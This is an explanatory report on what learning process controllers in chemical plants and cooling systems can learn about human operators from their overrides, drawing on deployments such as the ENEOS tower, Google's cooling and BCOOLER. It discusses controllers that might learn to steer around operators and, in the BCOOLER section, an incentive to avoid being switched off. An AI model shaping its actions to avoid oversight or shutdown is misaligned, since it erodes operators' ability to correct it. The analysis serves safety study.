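# What industrial controllers can learn about people from operator overrides

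## Operators, plants and learning controllers

Process control keeps an industrial plant at the temperatures, pressures, flows and levels its owners want by continuously adjusting valves, pumps and heaters. Software makes most of the adjustments while people in a control room supervise. Engineers have recently begun adding controllers that learn from data, and a few now run parts of chemical plants and cooling systems.

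Distillation is a good example of how operators and control software interact. A distillation column separates a liquid mixture by boiling it. A heater at the bottom, the reboiler, drives vapour up through a stack of trays while liquid runs down over them. More heat gives a sharper separation, until the vapour rises so fast that it keeps the liquid from running down and the column floods. Suppose a controller has been raising the heat all morning to get more out of the column. The operator notices that the pressure difference between bottom and top is climbing, a sign that flooding is near, switches the reboiler loop to manual and turns down the heat. An hour later the operator returns control to the software by switching the loop back to automatic, a step called the handback.

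A learning controller may learn nothing from that hour. But it might learn to predict when an operator will step in, or gradually shift towards actions that operators don't override.

Some people in AI safety hope to build useful systems without a human model, meaning any internal representation that predicts what people do, want or approve of. Plant control looks like a promising place to try this because few people appear in its data. But if a controller can learn a model of its operators from their interventions alone, having few people in the data does less to prevent a human model than it seems to.

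### The layers of plant control

*Understand Advanced Process Control*, from the American Institute of Chemical Engineers (AIChE), sorts control into four tiers. The bottom tier consists of sensors and valves. Above it are regulatory controllers, each of which holds a single measurement at its setpoint, a target value set by a person or another system. Most are proportional-integral-derivative (PID) controllers, which add up three corrections based on the present error, the accumulated error and how fast the error is changing. The third tier, advanced control, manages many variables of a process unit together. The top tier, production control, extends beyond a single unit.

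The standard method in the advanced tier is model predictive control, or MPC. Badgwell and Qin (2002), in *Industrial Model Predictive Control*, define it as a class of algorithms that use an explicit model of the process to compute a series of future moves. Typically the controller makes the first move, measures again and recomputes. Engineers divide the variables into those the controller may move, those it must keep within limits, and disturbances it can measure but not change. They build the model by deliberately moving the inputs and recording how the plant responds (Qin and Badgwell, 2003). *Switching off*, Boder's account as a consultant of why operators disable such controllers, explains that they make money by holding a variable steadier, which lets the plant run with its average closer to the limit, and that a computer can do this every minute of the day.

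MPC is well established in refining. The vendors Qin and Badgwell surveyed in mid-1999 reported 4,542 linear MPC applications, at least 1,985 of them in refineries. MPC has spread less outside refining than its promoters expected around 1990, according to the lecture slides *Supervisory control*, which also list manual control as "still common".

The same slides put the operator on two levels of this stack, beside MPC and beside the optimiser above it, because a person can do either job. The Health and Safety Laboratory (2016), a British government laboratory, cites a safety-engineering definition of the basic control system that includes the operator's actions. So by the industry's own descriptions, what a controller acts on may already include a person.

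ABB's *Essentials of Safety Instrumented Systems* describes the usual order of events, in which an alarm alerts the operator to a rising temperature or pressure, and an automatic safety system takes over if the operator cannot fix it. HSE, the British regulator for workplace safety, distinguishes trips, which bring the equipment to a safe state once a measurement passes a set point, from interlocks, which block a dangerous command whether it comes from a person or from the control system. Both should be independent enough of ordinary control that one fault does not disable everything. HSE says that, in a well-designed system, engineers typically assume an operator fails to take the correct action one time in ten, and that one in a hundred is about the best they can claim. A controller whose behaviour made operators less likely to step in would weaken a safeguard that is already limited.

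### What operators do, and what reaches the controller

In an operator override, a human replaces the action the controller chose, whether by manual control, a narrowed limit or a shutdown. The proposed action is the one the controller chose, and the executed action is the one applied to the plant. If the controller proposes 12 tonnes of steam an hour and the operator holds the valve at 10, the column responds to 10. The controller's records may contain the 12, the 10 or both, depending on how logging is set up.

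Automatic devices can also make the executed action differ from the one the controller chose. Electronic Design's *"Reinforcement Learning" Fuels the Rise of Adaptive Controllers* (2026) describes safety shields, programs that check a learning controller's actions before they reach the plant and change or reject the unsafe ones. Control engineers also use the word "override" for automatic devices. In a column design from Siemens, a second controller takes over the steam valve when the pressure difference across the column exceeds a limit. It can do this even in manual mode, because the manual switch is upstream of the selector, so the executed action may differ from the operator's as well. Anyone who wants to know what a controller has learned about people must first separate these automatic overrides from human ones, and a list of valve positions is not enough to do that.

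Manual mode is the bluntest human intervention because the controller's output no longer reaches the valve, though the controller may keep calculating. Plant systems mark each loop as automatic or manual, and if the designers pass that mark to the learning controller, its data will show the override. If they don't, the controller receives measurements with changes that its own actions don't explain, much as it would if a pump were wearing out. Bougie, Onishi and Tsuruoka, in *Data-Efficient Reinforcement Learning from Controller Guidance with Integrated Self-Supervision for Process Control*, note that skilled operators commonly take over by hand during disturbances such as heavy rain or a change in the feed, which PID loops handle badly. Manual periods therefore cluster when the plant is already behaving unusually.

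A setpoint change is harder to classify, because it can be an instruction or an override. When an operator gives a controller a new temperature to hold, that is an instruction, and the controller receives all of it as a number, without the reason for it. But many learning controllers choose the setpoints themselves. Electronic Design reports that safety-critical plants rarely accept a learning program that drives valves directly, so most put it above or beside a conventional controller. If the program writes a setpoint and the operator types in a different one, the operator has overridden the program.

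Narrowed limits are easy to miss. Boder describes a refinery where the optimiser on the catalytic cracker, the unit that breaks heavy oil into lighter products, had been switched off for a long time. Operators had gradually narrowed the limits on most of the flows, temperatures and pressures until the software had no room to optimise. He calls this the most common problem he has seen with such controllers. An MPC controller receives the limits as numbers and plans within them, and every linear product in Qin and Badgwell's survey could handle hard limits on the variables it adjusted. If an operator set a limit of 10, a learned policy that didn't receive the limit as an input would keep proposing 12 and getting 10, perhaps for weeks.

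A shutdown may leave the least information behind. The stream of experience can end when an operator switches off the controller or stops the unit, or when the unit trips automatically. Boder adds that operators with a problem in one area tend to switch off the whole controller, so a large controller loses stretches of operation that had nothing wrong with them.

Why an operator steps in depends on the person as well as the plant. Some of Boder's reasons are technical, such as a model that has drifted or an important constraint missing from the controller. Others are human, such as a shift that missed the training or an operator who simply likes running the plant by hand. An engineer in Control Global's *Under the Hood with MPC* says that the "safety cushion" operators keep between the plant and its real limits varies with their knowledge and experience. The override rule describes the probability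 that an operator steps in, and what the operator then does, given the plant's state and the proposed action. This rule can differ between shifts.

### How a controller learns

Most of the learning controllers discussed here use reinforcement learning, in which a program improves its decisions by trying them and scoring the results. *A Survey and Tutorial of Reinforcement Learning Methods in Process Systems Engineering* (Bloor, del Rio Chanona and colleagues, 2025) uses a simple process as an example. The state is the temperature and concentration, each at one of a few levels. The action is a choice such as "high coolant flow". If the temperature is medium, high coolant flow has a 90% chance of bringing it down to low and a 10% chance of leaving it unchanged because of a disturbance. The program receives a score after each step. Process engineers often write this score as a "cost" for missing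 the target or using energy, while most of the field writes it as a "reward", which is the same quantity with the opposite sign.

The program chooses actions using a policy, which Barto, in *Reinforcement Learning*, defines as a function that assigns a probability to each possible action in each state. The program adjusts its policy to increase the return, which is the total reward over time, usually with later rewards counting for less. Many methods do this by estimating values. A value is the expected return from a given state, or from a given action in that state, so it lets the program account for later consequences when it chooses an action. For example, if adding heat now tends to lead to an hour in manual mode, and the plant earns less in manual, the estimated value of adding heat falls, even if the calculation has no variable for the operator.

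The standard theory assumes that the next state depends only on the present state and action. An operator can break that assumption, because somebody who has had two scares this morning may intervene earlier than the temperatures alone would suggest. Unless the state includes the morning's history, the controller's data will make the plant look noisier than it is.

A controller can learn in a simulator, from historical logs or in the running plant. Bougie and colleagues used a simulator of a vinyl acetate plant with 109 sensors. Their program adjusted a few PID controllers once a minute for sixty simulated minutes, and received a reward of 1 whenever the process was within 1% of its steady target and 0 otherwise. A simulator like this models equipment, chemistry and weather, but it includes no human interventions to learn from unless a programmer adds a simulated operator.

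Logs, by contrast, contain the results of whatever past operators did. Engineers call them closed-loop data if an operator or controller was adjusting the inputs in response to the outputs when the logs were recorded. Learning from logs is not new. One commercial product in Qin and Badgwell's survey fitted a neural network to historical records to model the plant's steady behaviour, and used deliberate tests only to model how the plant moves between steady states.

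Electronic Design describes the common sequence for learning controllers as training in a simulated copy of the plant, then extensive validation, then limited online learning on the real plant. HSE's guidance, whose latest dated reference is from 1996, calls a learning system in direct control of a process "novel" and asks for a risk assessment. When a controller learns online, the overrides are responses to its own proposals, so it can learn by trial and error which proposals people let through.

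### Three meanings of "learning about operators"

Suppose the toy process also has an operator, who blocks half of the controller's proposals for high coolant at medium temperature. When a proposal is blocked, the flow and the temperature stay the same. Out of 100 proposals, 50 go through, and about 45 of those cool the process. A model fitted to the executed actions will correctly estimate the chance of cooling at 90%, while a model fitted to the proposed actions will estimate it at 45%. The second model doesn't represent the operator, so the coolant appears half as effective as it is. This is absorbed operator behaviour, in which operator reactions appear in a learned model as properties of the plant.

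Operator prediction means forecasting interventions better than the plant's physical state alone allows. Predicting that an operator will act when a column is about to flood doesn't qualify, because the physical state is enough to predict it. If only the night shift blocks the controller's actions, a controller with access to the clock can predict blocks better than temperature and concentration alone would allow. This models people only in the limited sense of capturing when they intervene, and it may not affect what the controller does.

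A controller steers around operators when it chooses actions because they change whether or how an operator intervenes. In the toy process, the controller might propose medium coolant twice in a row because the operator never blocks medium. It could do this by explicitly forecasting what the operator will do, or simply because it learned different values for the two routes in training.

All three are easy to confuse with learning about the plant. A controller may keep away from a limit because the plant runs badly there. A flooded column separates poorly, which lowers the reward, so a controller trained in a simulator with no operator would also learn to avoid flooding. Staying clear of a limit is therefore not, by itself, evidence that a controller has learned anything about people. Operators also step in mostly where the plant runs badly, and in those cases both explanations predict the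 same behaviour. The predictions differ when the operator changes and the plant doesn't. If a controller holds back further on a nervous operator's shift than on a relaxed one's, with the same measurements and the same limits entered, the physics of the column will not explain the difference.

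## How learning controllers in real plants handle operators taking over

Testing whether a controller treats a nervous operator differently from a relaxed one requires a plant where a learning controller runs and people sometimes take over from it. Companies have described only a few such plants in detail, mostly to report energy savings, but their accounts show where an override could affect what the controller learns and where it couldn't.

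### The purification tower at Yokkaichi

ENEOS Materials' synthetic rubber plant at Yokkaichi in Japan distils one ingredient, butadiene, from a mixture of hydrocarbons with similar boiling points. Conventional controllers ran most of this process but couldn't control one purification tower. According to Control Global's *How ENEOS put reinforcement learning in control of a chemical plant*, a 2026 conference report sponsored by Yokogawa, which made the learning controller, operators adjusted two of the tower's valves about every 15 minutes. They were trying to keep the liquid level steady while using as much waste heat as possible. The results varied with the operator's expertise, according to Chemical Processing's *Full-Scale Distillation Control Project Demonstrates Process Autonomy Using Artificial Intelligence*.

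ENEOS chose the tower because its operators still had to act frequently. Yoshiro Sakura, an ENEOS manager, said the team didn't want to replace conventional controllers where they already worked well. So the tower's valve records from before the project are mostly records of what people did.

Yokogawa and the Nara Institute of Science and Technology developed the learning method, factorial kernel dynamic policy programming (FKDPP), in 2018. The program learned on a simulator of the tower. Donepudi, Wicmandy and colleagues, all at Yokogawa or its subsidiary KBC, report in *Smart control, real impact* (2025) that FKDPP needs only about 30 learning iterations to stably control simulated processes such as distillation.

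The published accounts differ on where the simulator came from. Yokogawa (2022) said that the plant model came from design information. According to the 2026 report, the team built it from actual plant data. In the workflow that Donepudi and colleagues describe, a deep-learning program generates the simulator from two years of process history. These accounts might be compatible if engineers tuned a design-based model to plant data. A simulator fitted to records of a tower that people adjusted every 15 minutes could reflect some of their habits, while one built from design information alone would not.

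The companies checked the controller against past operating data and then live data. Their listed checks included whether veteran operators were satisfied with its instructions. Engineers sent the model back for more training if they couldn't explain its behaviour or its energy benefit was unclear. Then, for six months, operators reviewed its recommendations and typed the ones they accepted into the plant's ordinary control system.

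Those six months must have produced a lot of information about which proposals operators accept. None of the accounts mentions whether anyone kept the rejected recommendations or trained on them. Even if nobody did, the operators' opinions could shape the controller through the engineers, who decided which version to install. If engineers prefer versions that satisfy veteran operators, they will tend to end up with a controller whose proposals veterans accept, even if the training data contains nothing about people.

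The controller then moved the valves itself for 840 hours, from 17 January to 21 February 2022. Sakura said the controller needed no manual takeover in that time and made no product outside its quality limits. The published accounts give no other count of interventions.

That count of zero takeovers is less informative than it looks. Chemical Processing reports that the project required at least 30 days entirely under the program's control, which gave the staff a reason to leave it alone. But in Yokogawa's customer story *"A world's first" is now routine*, a member of the plant's staff recalls several phone calls during the 35 days from operators asking whether they could stop the AI. They were nervous because it moved the valves in ways they hadn't thought of. A log of takeovers would not show these calls, although the operators were clearly reacting to the controller's actions.

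The trial resumed after a maintenance shutdown and continued for about a year. Yokogawa (2023) then announced that ENEOS would formally adopt the controller, and reported that it used 40% less steam than manual control. By the time of the 2026 report, it had run for more than four years and, according to Sakura, had no model-related problems. Operators can still stop it and return to the ordinary control system. Engineers also put rule-based limits on its actions and kept the existing alarms and interlocks active. None of the accounts gives the number of takeovers since February 2022.

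The controller probably doesn't learn from takeovers by itself. Donepudi and colleagues describe FKDPP as "constantly learning", but in their workflow the learning happens in the simulator, before deployment. They also report that the controller resumed work after the shutdown without retraining, and Yokogawa's 2023 announcement also says the same model stayed in use. The customer story contradicts the claim that the model stayed the same. It reports that a new, more stable version started in April 2022, after Yokogawa had studied the controller's behaviour and ENEOS's own data analyses. Plant staff were also working on a further version that would hold the level within about 2% of its target instead of 5%. Whichever account is right, engineers made any changes, and the controller in the plant appears to have stayed fixed between versions.

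### Cooling systems that keep learning

Data-centre cooling is a better place to look for learning from overrides because some of its controllers kept training after they took control. In 2016 Google and its AI laboratory DeepMind built a program that recommended cooling settings, which operators vetted and applied. The operators told the developers that this took too much effort and supervision, and asked whether they could get similar savings without applying the settings by hand.

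*Safety-first AI for autonomous data centre cooling and industrial control* (Gamble and Gao, 2018) describes the version that followed. Every five minutes, it takes readings from thousands of sensors, and neural networks predict how different combinations of actions would affect future energy use. The program drops the actions it has low confidence in and checks the rest against safety limits that the operators defined. It sends the best one to the data centre, where the local control system checks it again. Operators can leave AI mode at any time, which returns the cooling to the on-site rules, and a human override takes priority over the program's actions.

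At launch the program improved cooling efficiency by 12% over the historical baseline. Nine months later the improvement was around 30%, and the number of training examples had grown from roughly 12 million to more than 80 million. Gamble and Gao attribute the gain to the additional data. They don't say whether that data included periods when operators had taken over, or whether the program could detect those periods.

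Reviewers disagree on whether this was reinforcement learning. *A Review of Safe Reinforcement Learning Methods for Modern Power Systems* (2024) treats it as such, while *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) does not count it unless a public primary source shows that it wasn't predictive control. The label matters little here, because either kind of program could pick up the effects of operators if it learns from records that include them.

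Luo, Paduraru and colleagues (2022), in *Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning*, explain much more about how people could take over. Working at DeepMind, Google and the building-management company Trane Technologies, they adapted Google's algorithm to a university campus and a building with shops, restaurants, apartments and a clinic. Each site had a chiller plant, which makes cold water for air conditioning. The program, BCOOLER, chose up to 12 settings every five minutes, including water temperatures and the number of pumps running. Its reward was the negative of the plant's energy use.

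BCOOLER generated up to 100,000 candidate actions that respected the fixed limits on the settings. For each candidate, ten neural networks predicted the average power use over the next 15 minutes, along with 24 quantities, such as temperatures, that had to stay within bounds. The program discarded candidates that were predicted to break a bound. It usually chose the remaining candidate with the lowest predicted power use, after penalizing those for which the ten networks' predictions differed. About 5% of the time, it tried a promising action with a less certain prediction. The team retrained the networks every day on all the data collected so far.

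By default, each plant ran on a fixed set of rules called the sequence of operations. BCOOLER took control only after an operator flipped a switch. It lost control automatically if it broke a constraint by more than the allowed amount or couldn't find a permissible action. The DeepMind team and the building-management company could each also switch it off if they were uncomfortable with its recommendations, and it then stayed off until someone at Trane flipped the switch again. Luo and colleagues don't report how often any of this happened.

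Most changes of control in the experiment were scheduled rather than prompted by discomfort. To compare BCOOLER with the rules, the team alternated them daily for three months at each site, and found energy savings of about 9% and 13%. BCOOLER's recommendations could not affect this schedule, so it could not learn to avoid the changeovers. A worried engineer's decision to shut it down, however, depends on what BCOOLER has just recommended.

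Whether such a shutdown affected the training depends on which data the team used. At first, most of their data came from periods when the rules controlled the plant. The rules produced the same settings so consistently that the networks learned to ignore the actions and predict energy use from the plant's condition alone. The team eventually trained only on data BCOOLER had generated, even though they had about ten times as much from the rules. This would also have excluded most of the data from after a takeover, since the rules controlled the plant by then.

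Some effects of operators taking over may have remained in BCOOLER's data. Its score for an action at 2:00 was the average power use from 2:00 to 2:15. If an engineer switched BCOOLER off at 2:05, the last ten minutes of that average would reflect power use under the rules. The rules used more energy on average, so recommendations made just before BCOOLER was switched off would look slightly worse than they were, unless the team removed those examples. This effect, which Luo and colleagues don't discuss, could lead a controller to avoid recommendations that worry people.

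The effect would probably have been tiny, because it could change only the last few recommendations before each shutdown. BCOOLER's predictions also stopped at 15 minutes, so its calculations did not include the hours it might lose after a shutdown. A controller that planned a day ahead would have had a much stronger incentive to avoid being switched off.

People influenced BCOOLER far more by setting its constraints than by switching it on or off. It had to respect 59 constraints on its actions and 24 on the resulting measurements, which the team drew up with Trane and the facility managers. Some depended on values that a manager had picked. The managers had never had to specify their requirements so precisely, and sometimes the constraints conflicted so badly that they ruled out every action. The team also found several cases where the rule-based controller had taken an action that BCOOLER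 was forbidden to take, and worked with Trane to relax the constraints. Luo and colleagues suggest using direct human feedback in future to teach the program how to behave at different sites.

Like BCOOLER, another cooling project found that historical records made poor training data. In *Data center cooling using model-predictive control*, Lazic, Boutilier and colleagues (2018) let a program explore the controls of a large data centre's server floor for a few hours, after which it could regulate temperature and airflow safely. A University of Waterloo slide summary of the same title reports that a simple linear model was sufficient and that the controller was more cost-effective than controllers based on non-exploratory data. Data from a few hours of deliberate exploration also reflect operators' habits much less than years of ordinary records do.

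Other cooling deployments exist, but there is less evidence of lasting ones than their number suggests. The 2024 power-systems review mentions reinforcement-learning agents that took over a 15,000-square-metre commercial building in northern Europe in 2020, and an energy system for buildings and data centres across Canada from the telecoms company TELUS and the Vector Institute. *Artificial Intelligence for Energy Optimization in Data Centers* (2026) notes that very large data centres have used neural models to tune cooling setpoints. But the 2026 economics survey bases its case for reinforcement learning in commercial cooling on BCOOLER, which it notes was two field experiments rather than a broad, lasting rollout.

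### Learning from the operators' own records

Unlike the BCOOLER team, some engineers want to learn from records of experienced people running a process well. Offline reinforcement learning does this by training a policy on a fixed set of records, with no further trials. According to the same 2024 review, DeepThermal, a controller trained only on historical operating data, has improved combustion at four large coal-fired power plants in China. If operators adjusted the boilers during the years those records cover, DeepThermal learned partly from their habits.

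*HOFLON* (Durkin, Stolte and Mercangöz, 2025) details a method of this kind for plant start-ups and changes from one product grade to another. These tasks have long depended on a few expert operators, many of whom are now retiring. A program trained on records has to estimate the value of actions that nobody tried, and some of those estimates will be too high. If it always picks the action with the highest estimated value, it will favor the actions it overestimates most.

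HOFLON deals with this by learning two models from the records. The first, a critic, predicts how well things will go after a given action in a given state. Durkin and colleagues train it on the sum of the rewards that followed each recorded action, with each reward multiplied by 0.9 for every step into the future. The second, an autoencoder, is a neural network that compresses each recorded combination of state and action into a few numbers and then reconstructs the combination from them. It reconstructs unfamiliar combinations less accurately than familiar ones, so its error roughly measures how far a combination is from those in the records.

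Both models are then frozen. At each step, the controller searches for the action a that gives the highest value of

Q(s, a) − λ₁ · E(s, a) − λ₂ · (change from the previous action)²

where s is the plant's present state, Q is the critic's prediction and E is the autoencoder's error. The weight λ₁ sets how strongly the controller avoids unfamiliar combinations, and λ₂ how strongly it avoids sudden moves.

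Operators' past actions influence the controller through E, the autoencoder's error. Suppose the operators in the records always cut the steam to 10 tonnes an hour when the pressure difference across a column was high. The critic rates 12 tonnes better than 10 by 1.0, the error for 10 tonnes is close to zero, and λ₁ is 0.08, the value that Durkin and colleagues used for one of their plants. Leaving aside the term for sudden moves, if the error for 12 tonnes is 5, the penalty is 0.4 and the controller chooses 12. If the error is 20, the penalty is 1.6 and the controller stays with the operators' 10. The penalty therefore discourages the controller from departing from what operators did, but it also grows when the plant itself is in an unfamiliar condition, because that raises E too.

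With human records, the autoencoder would be a simple human model in the broad sense, a model of what operators tend to do in each situation. It wouldn't necessarily encode when they override a controller. Records of people running a plant by hand contain no controller proposals to reject, so the override rule can't be learned from those records. The critic would also depend on people, because each recorded return includes the effects of whatever the operators did next. If they always rescued the plant after a risky move, the move would look reasonably safe, but HOFLON would have to make the rescue itself.

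Durkin and colleagues tested HOFLON only in simulation, using no data from operators. For a polymer reactor, they generated 100 start-ups with two conventional feedback controllers with randomly varied tuning. HOFLON then averaged a total reward of 13,044 per start-up, compared with 10,135 for those controllers and 10,583 for implicit Q-learning, a leading offline method that stays closer to recorded actions. It also kept the polymer concentration and temperature closer to their targets than either did.

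The second test, a grade change on a simulated paper machine, gave more mixed results. HOFLON tracked the paper's ash and moisture content better than the original controllers, but tracked its weight per square metre worse. The article gives the same reward figures for this machine as for the reactor, almost certainly because of a copying error, so its claim of a higher reward here is hard to assess. The reactor result still shows that the method can improve on mediocre automatic control. Whether it can capture a retiring expert's skill, or what else it would pick up from one, has not been tested.

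### What the accounts leave out

The table compares four of these systems. "Not stated" means that the accounts discussed above don't give the fact.

| System | Learns after deployment? | Which action is logged? | Is an override flagged? | Are overridden periods used for training? | Who can take over? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ENEOS tower | Apparently not; engineers revise the model | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated; no takeovers in the 35-day test | Operators; automatic safety systems |
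| Google data centres | Yes, as data accumulates | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated | Operators; automatic fallback to a neutral state |
| BCOOLER | Yes, retrained daily | Not stated | Not stated | Probably mostly excluded, because the team dropped data from the rules | Building-management company; DeepMind team; automatic fallback to the rules |
| HOFLON (simulation only) | No, both models are frozen | The action of the simulated controller | Does not apply | Does not apply | Nobody; the simulation has no operator |

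Luo and colleagues don't specify whether the networks learned from the proposed action or the executed one. The difference matters because the building-management system at the BCOOLER sites could modify an action before passing it to the equipment.

None of these accounts reports a controller that predicted its operators' interventions or acted to avoid them. This is expected for the ENEOS tower, whether or not such learning is possible elsewhere. A frozen policy without memory always proposes the same valve positions for the same measurements. When an operator takes over, the valve positions and measurements change, but the policy doesn't.

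Such a policy could work around operators only if it had learned to do so in training, from operators who reacted to its proposals. A simulator of equipment and chemistry includes no operators. Even a simulator fitted to the tower's old records would contain, at most, people's reactions to the tower, because no learning controller was making proposals at the time. The engineers might still arrive at a controller that suits its operators quite well by replacing versions that operators dislike until they have one that operators leave alone, but the engineers would have done the learning rather than the controller.

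Google's system and BCOOLER both trained on the results of their own actions while people could switch them off. To find out whether the shutdowns changed what the systems recommended, we would need to know when each shutdown happened, what the system recommended before it, and what it recommended in similar conditions after the next retraining. Neither team's account includes these details.

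## How much plant records reveal about operators

The published accounts rarely mention when people took over from these controllers, but the plants probably stored that information. *A Framework for Plant Topology Extraction Using Process Mining and Alarm Data* (2020) describes a typical plant control system as having a stream of timestamped measurements, such as temperature, pressure, level and flow, and a log of event messages, nearly all about alarms. The system can log a message when an alarm activates, when an operator acknowledges it and when the reading returns to normal.

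*Managing the unexpected* (Amazu, Mietkiewicz and colleagues, 2025) reports that plants also log manual interventions, but companies rarely analyse these records. It adds that one gas company recorded such data in a way that made it hard to extract anything useful about behaviour.

### Traces of people in plant data

Suppose the controller on a distillation column received a year of these logs, including the actions it proposed and the actions actually executed. The times of the overrides might show that most of them come just after a shift change. Their size would show how far the operator's steam flow was from the controller's, and their duration would show how long the operator waited before handing back control. The delay between an alarm and the first manual move would roughly measure how alert the operator was. With access to the clock, the controller could compare shifts. It might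 also learn habitual setpoints, for example that one operator always enters 10 tonnes an hour.

All of these traces can have physical causes too. A column may run differently on cold nights, and a long override may be due to a slow repair rather than a cautious operator.

Engineers already search alarm logs for patterns in what operators do. *Simultaneous Process Mining of Process Events and Operator Actions for Alarm Management* (Bántay, Dörgö and colleagues, 2022) presents a method that uses the start and end of each alarm and the operator actions it triggered. If every operator responds to an alarm the same way, a controller could easily learn to predict the response, but it would mostly be learning the plant's operating procedures. It would learn more about individual people from cases where their responses differ.

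### Predicting thermostat overrides

The best evidence that records can predict overrides comes from buildings, where smart thermostats have logged thousands of people changing automatic settings. For *Data-driven Identification of Occupant Thermostat-Behavior Dynamics* (2019), Kane and Sharma used records taken every five minutes in 27,764 homes. They concentrated on single-occupant homes, where people changed the thermostat by hand an average of 0.9 times a day. These changes were most common on weekday mid-mornings and in the evenings. Kane and Sharma suggest that some people were at home when the thermostat was programmed for an empty house, or went to bed earlier or later than the programmed time.

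People also made large corrections sooner than small ones. Half of the people who were 2°F too warm or too cold corrected the setting within about 30 minutes, while half of those who were 8°F off did so within about 15 minutes. More than half of these corrections replaced a setting that the same person had entered earlier, so they were not overrides of the automation.

Other researchers have estimated override rules from thermostat data. *CityLearn v2* (2024) describes grouping occupants by the setpoints they habitually choose, then estimating each group's probability of overriding, and then how large the change will be. Kaspar, Ouf and Eicker (2024), in *Data-Driven Occupant-Thermostat Override Models for Winter Heating in Quebec*, similarly divided occupants into "Average" and "Tolerant" types and modeled their overrides with logistic regression, which converts a weighted sum of inputs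 into a probability.

Overrides also depend on a household's history. *Factors Affecting Override Behavior during Demand Flexibility from High-Resolution Smart Thermostat Data* covers about 5,000 US households whose thermostats were adjusted automatically to reduce demand on the grid. A household's earlier overrides and earlier exposure to these adjustments helped to explain its later overrides, as did the weather and the type of housing. A dissertation, *Data-driven modeling of dynamic occupant thermostat override behavior for demand response applications*, found that routine and a gradual build-up of discomfort also affect overrides. In tests on simulated occupants, its method recovered the parameters that governed their behaviour using only data that a smart thermostat can observe, even with routine overrides mixed in. Real people may not follow the model as closely.

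These studies make it plausible that a controller could predict what operators will do, but operators differ from people at home. Operators follow procedures and are responsible for expensive equipment, while people at home mostly act for their own comfort. A plant also has only a few operators to learn from, although a controller might work with the same ones for years.

Some researchers want building controllers to take overrides into account. *Effects of occupant thermostat override behavior on residential demand response* used data from 701 Quebec households to add overrides to a simulated neighbourhood run by reinforcement learning. The simulated occupants overrode automatic temperature reductions about 21% of the time, giving the controller simulated human behaviour to learn from. *Impact analysis of personalized thermostat demand response* used more than 151,000 thermostat interactions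 to predict how adjustments tailored to each occupant would affect overrides. A controller designed to avoid overrides would choose its adjustments based on how occupants were predicted to react.

### Predicting mistakes in the control room

There is less evidence from control rooms, and the most detailed comes from a simulator. Amazu and colleagues asked 92 people, mainly chemical engineering master's students, to handle faults in a simulated formaldehyde plant. Each participant faced three scenarios: a failed pressure controller, a failed nitrogen supply, and a failed temperature controller that set off a flood of alarms. Four groups had different kinds of support, from paper procedures to AI suggestions.

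Using simulator logs from 87 participants, the team tried to predict who would fail to keep the plant under control. The inputs included how long people took to switch to manual, how many alarms went off, how many they acknowledged and how many plant displays they opened. The models also used the scenario and the type of support. The best model, a Bayesian network that represents how the variables depend on one another, was right 89.5% of the time.

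This result is less impressive than it sounds. Always guessing success would have been right about 72% of the time. Guessing from the scenario alone would have been right about 82% of the time, based on the model's own estimates of success in each scenario. The strongest predictor was the number of alarms, followed by the scenario, and both are closely tied to the plant's condition. In the alarm-flood scenario, the team defined failure as reaching a particular high-temperature alarm, which would itself have added to the alarm count.

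The delay before switching to manual didn't help to predict failure, though it might seem the most direct sign of alertness. Participants' reports of their workload and awareness didn't improve the predictions either. A logistic regression based on the logs was 86% accurate, and a version that could also use these reports was 84% accurate.

Amazu and colleagues were predicting failure rather than the next intervention, and several of their inputs were totals for the whole scenario. So their results don't show that a controller could forecast when an operator will step in.

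### A support system that models its operators

Some of the same researchers designed a support system that deliberately models operators, described in *Analyzing Operator States and the Impact of AI-Enhanced Decision Support* (Abbas, Amazu and colleagues, 2024). The first of its three parts is an influence diagram, a graph of how causes and decisions affect outcomes, which the team built from expert knowledge and the physics of the plant. The diagram detects a fault and selects the relevant step of the procedure. If that step requires a number, such as a valve opening, a reinforcement-learning agent trained for that fault suggests one. The operator sees the number only if it falls within a range calculated by the influence diagram. Otherwise, the screen shows just the range.

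The third part, a hidden Markov model, is meant to track how well the operator is coping. This kind of model uses observable data to infer which hidden state a process is in as it moves from one to another. This one had three hidden states and used plant measurements, alarms and the operator's interactions with the screen, second by second. If it predicts that the operator will fail, the system could offer more guidance, alert a supervisor or ask permission to take over. The operator would still make the final decision.

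The team tested the influence diagram and the reinforcement-learning agents with 47 chemical engineering graduate students, about half of whom received AI suggestions. The students with suggestions reacted faster, made more accurate corrections and reported less workload, but the consequences for the plant were about the same in both groups. The suggestions also became harder to follow during the alarm flood. In the article's comparison of the groups, students with suggestions were less aware of what was happening in the plant, which contradicts the claim of better situational awareness in its abstract. Mietkiewicz, Abbas and colleagues (2024) report the same trade-off in *Enhancing Control Room Operator Decision Making*.

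The team fitted the hidden Markov model to the logs only after the experiment, so the experiment can't show whether modelling the operator helped. They report that in the alarm-flood scenario the model predicted failure with 95.8% accuracy, sometimes well in advance. One hidden state appeared only in the records of participants who failed. The team identified this state by comparing the model's output with the known results, so the model could be less accurate with new operators. The state might also reflect a problem in the plant rather than a struggling operator, since an overheating reactor would affect the measurements whoever was in charge.

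The students also wore eye trackers and smartwatches and filled in questionnaires, but the team used these only to evaluate the system. The hidden Markov model did use information that a controller connected only to sensors and valves wouldn't have, such as how many procedures a participant had opened.

### An upper bound on what overrides can convey

The size of the override record limits what a controller can learn from it. Information theory measures this in bits, where one bit is the answer to a yes-or-no question whose two answers are equally likely. A rare event carries less information on average, because the answer is nearly always no. If an override has probability p at each step, knowing whether it happened provides on average at most

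H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

bits per step.

For example, a controller that acts every five minutes, as BCOOLER did, takes 105,120 steps a year. If operators override 1% of them, knowing which steps were overridden could add at most H(0.01) = 0.081 bits per step to the other data, or about 8,500 bits a year. This is roughly one kilobyte, about as much as a paragraph of plain text, and some of it would be about the plant rather than the people.

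The 1% is assumed, not measured at a plant. For comparison, the 0.9 manual changes a day in the homes Kane and Sharma studied would be about 0.3% of five-minute steps, if each change counted as one step.

The 8,500 bits already include the duration of each override, because the record shows when it starts and ends, but they don't include the values operators choose. If there are 100 possible values, each choice adds at most 6.6 bits, so a new value at each of the 1,051 overridden steps would add at most about 7,000 bits.

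Real overrides would probably convey much less, because they tend to last many steps. If they average an hour, the same 1% amounts to about 88 overrides a year. If each has a start time, a duration between five minutes and just under two hours, and a single value, it carries at most about 23 bits, which comes to about 2,000 bits a year.

| What the record contains | Assumptions | Most it could carry in a year |
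|---|---|---|
| Whether each step was overridden | 1% of 105,120 steps | 8,500 bits |
| The same, plus a value for each overridden step | 100 possible values | 15,500 bits |
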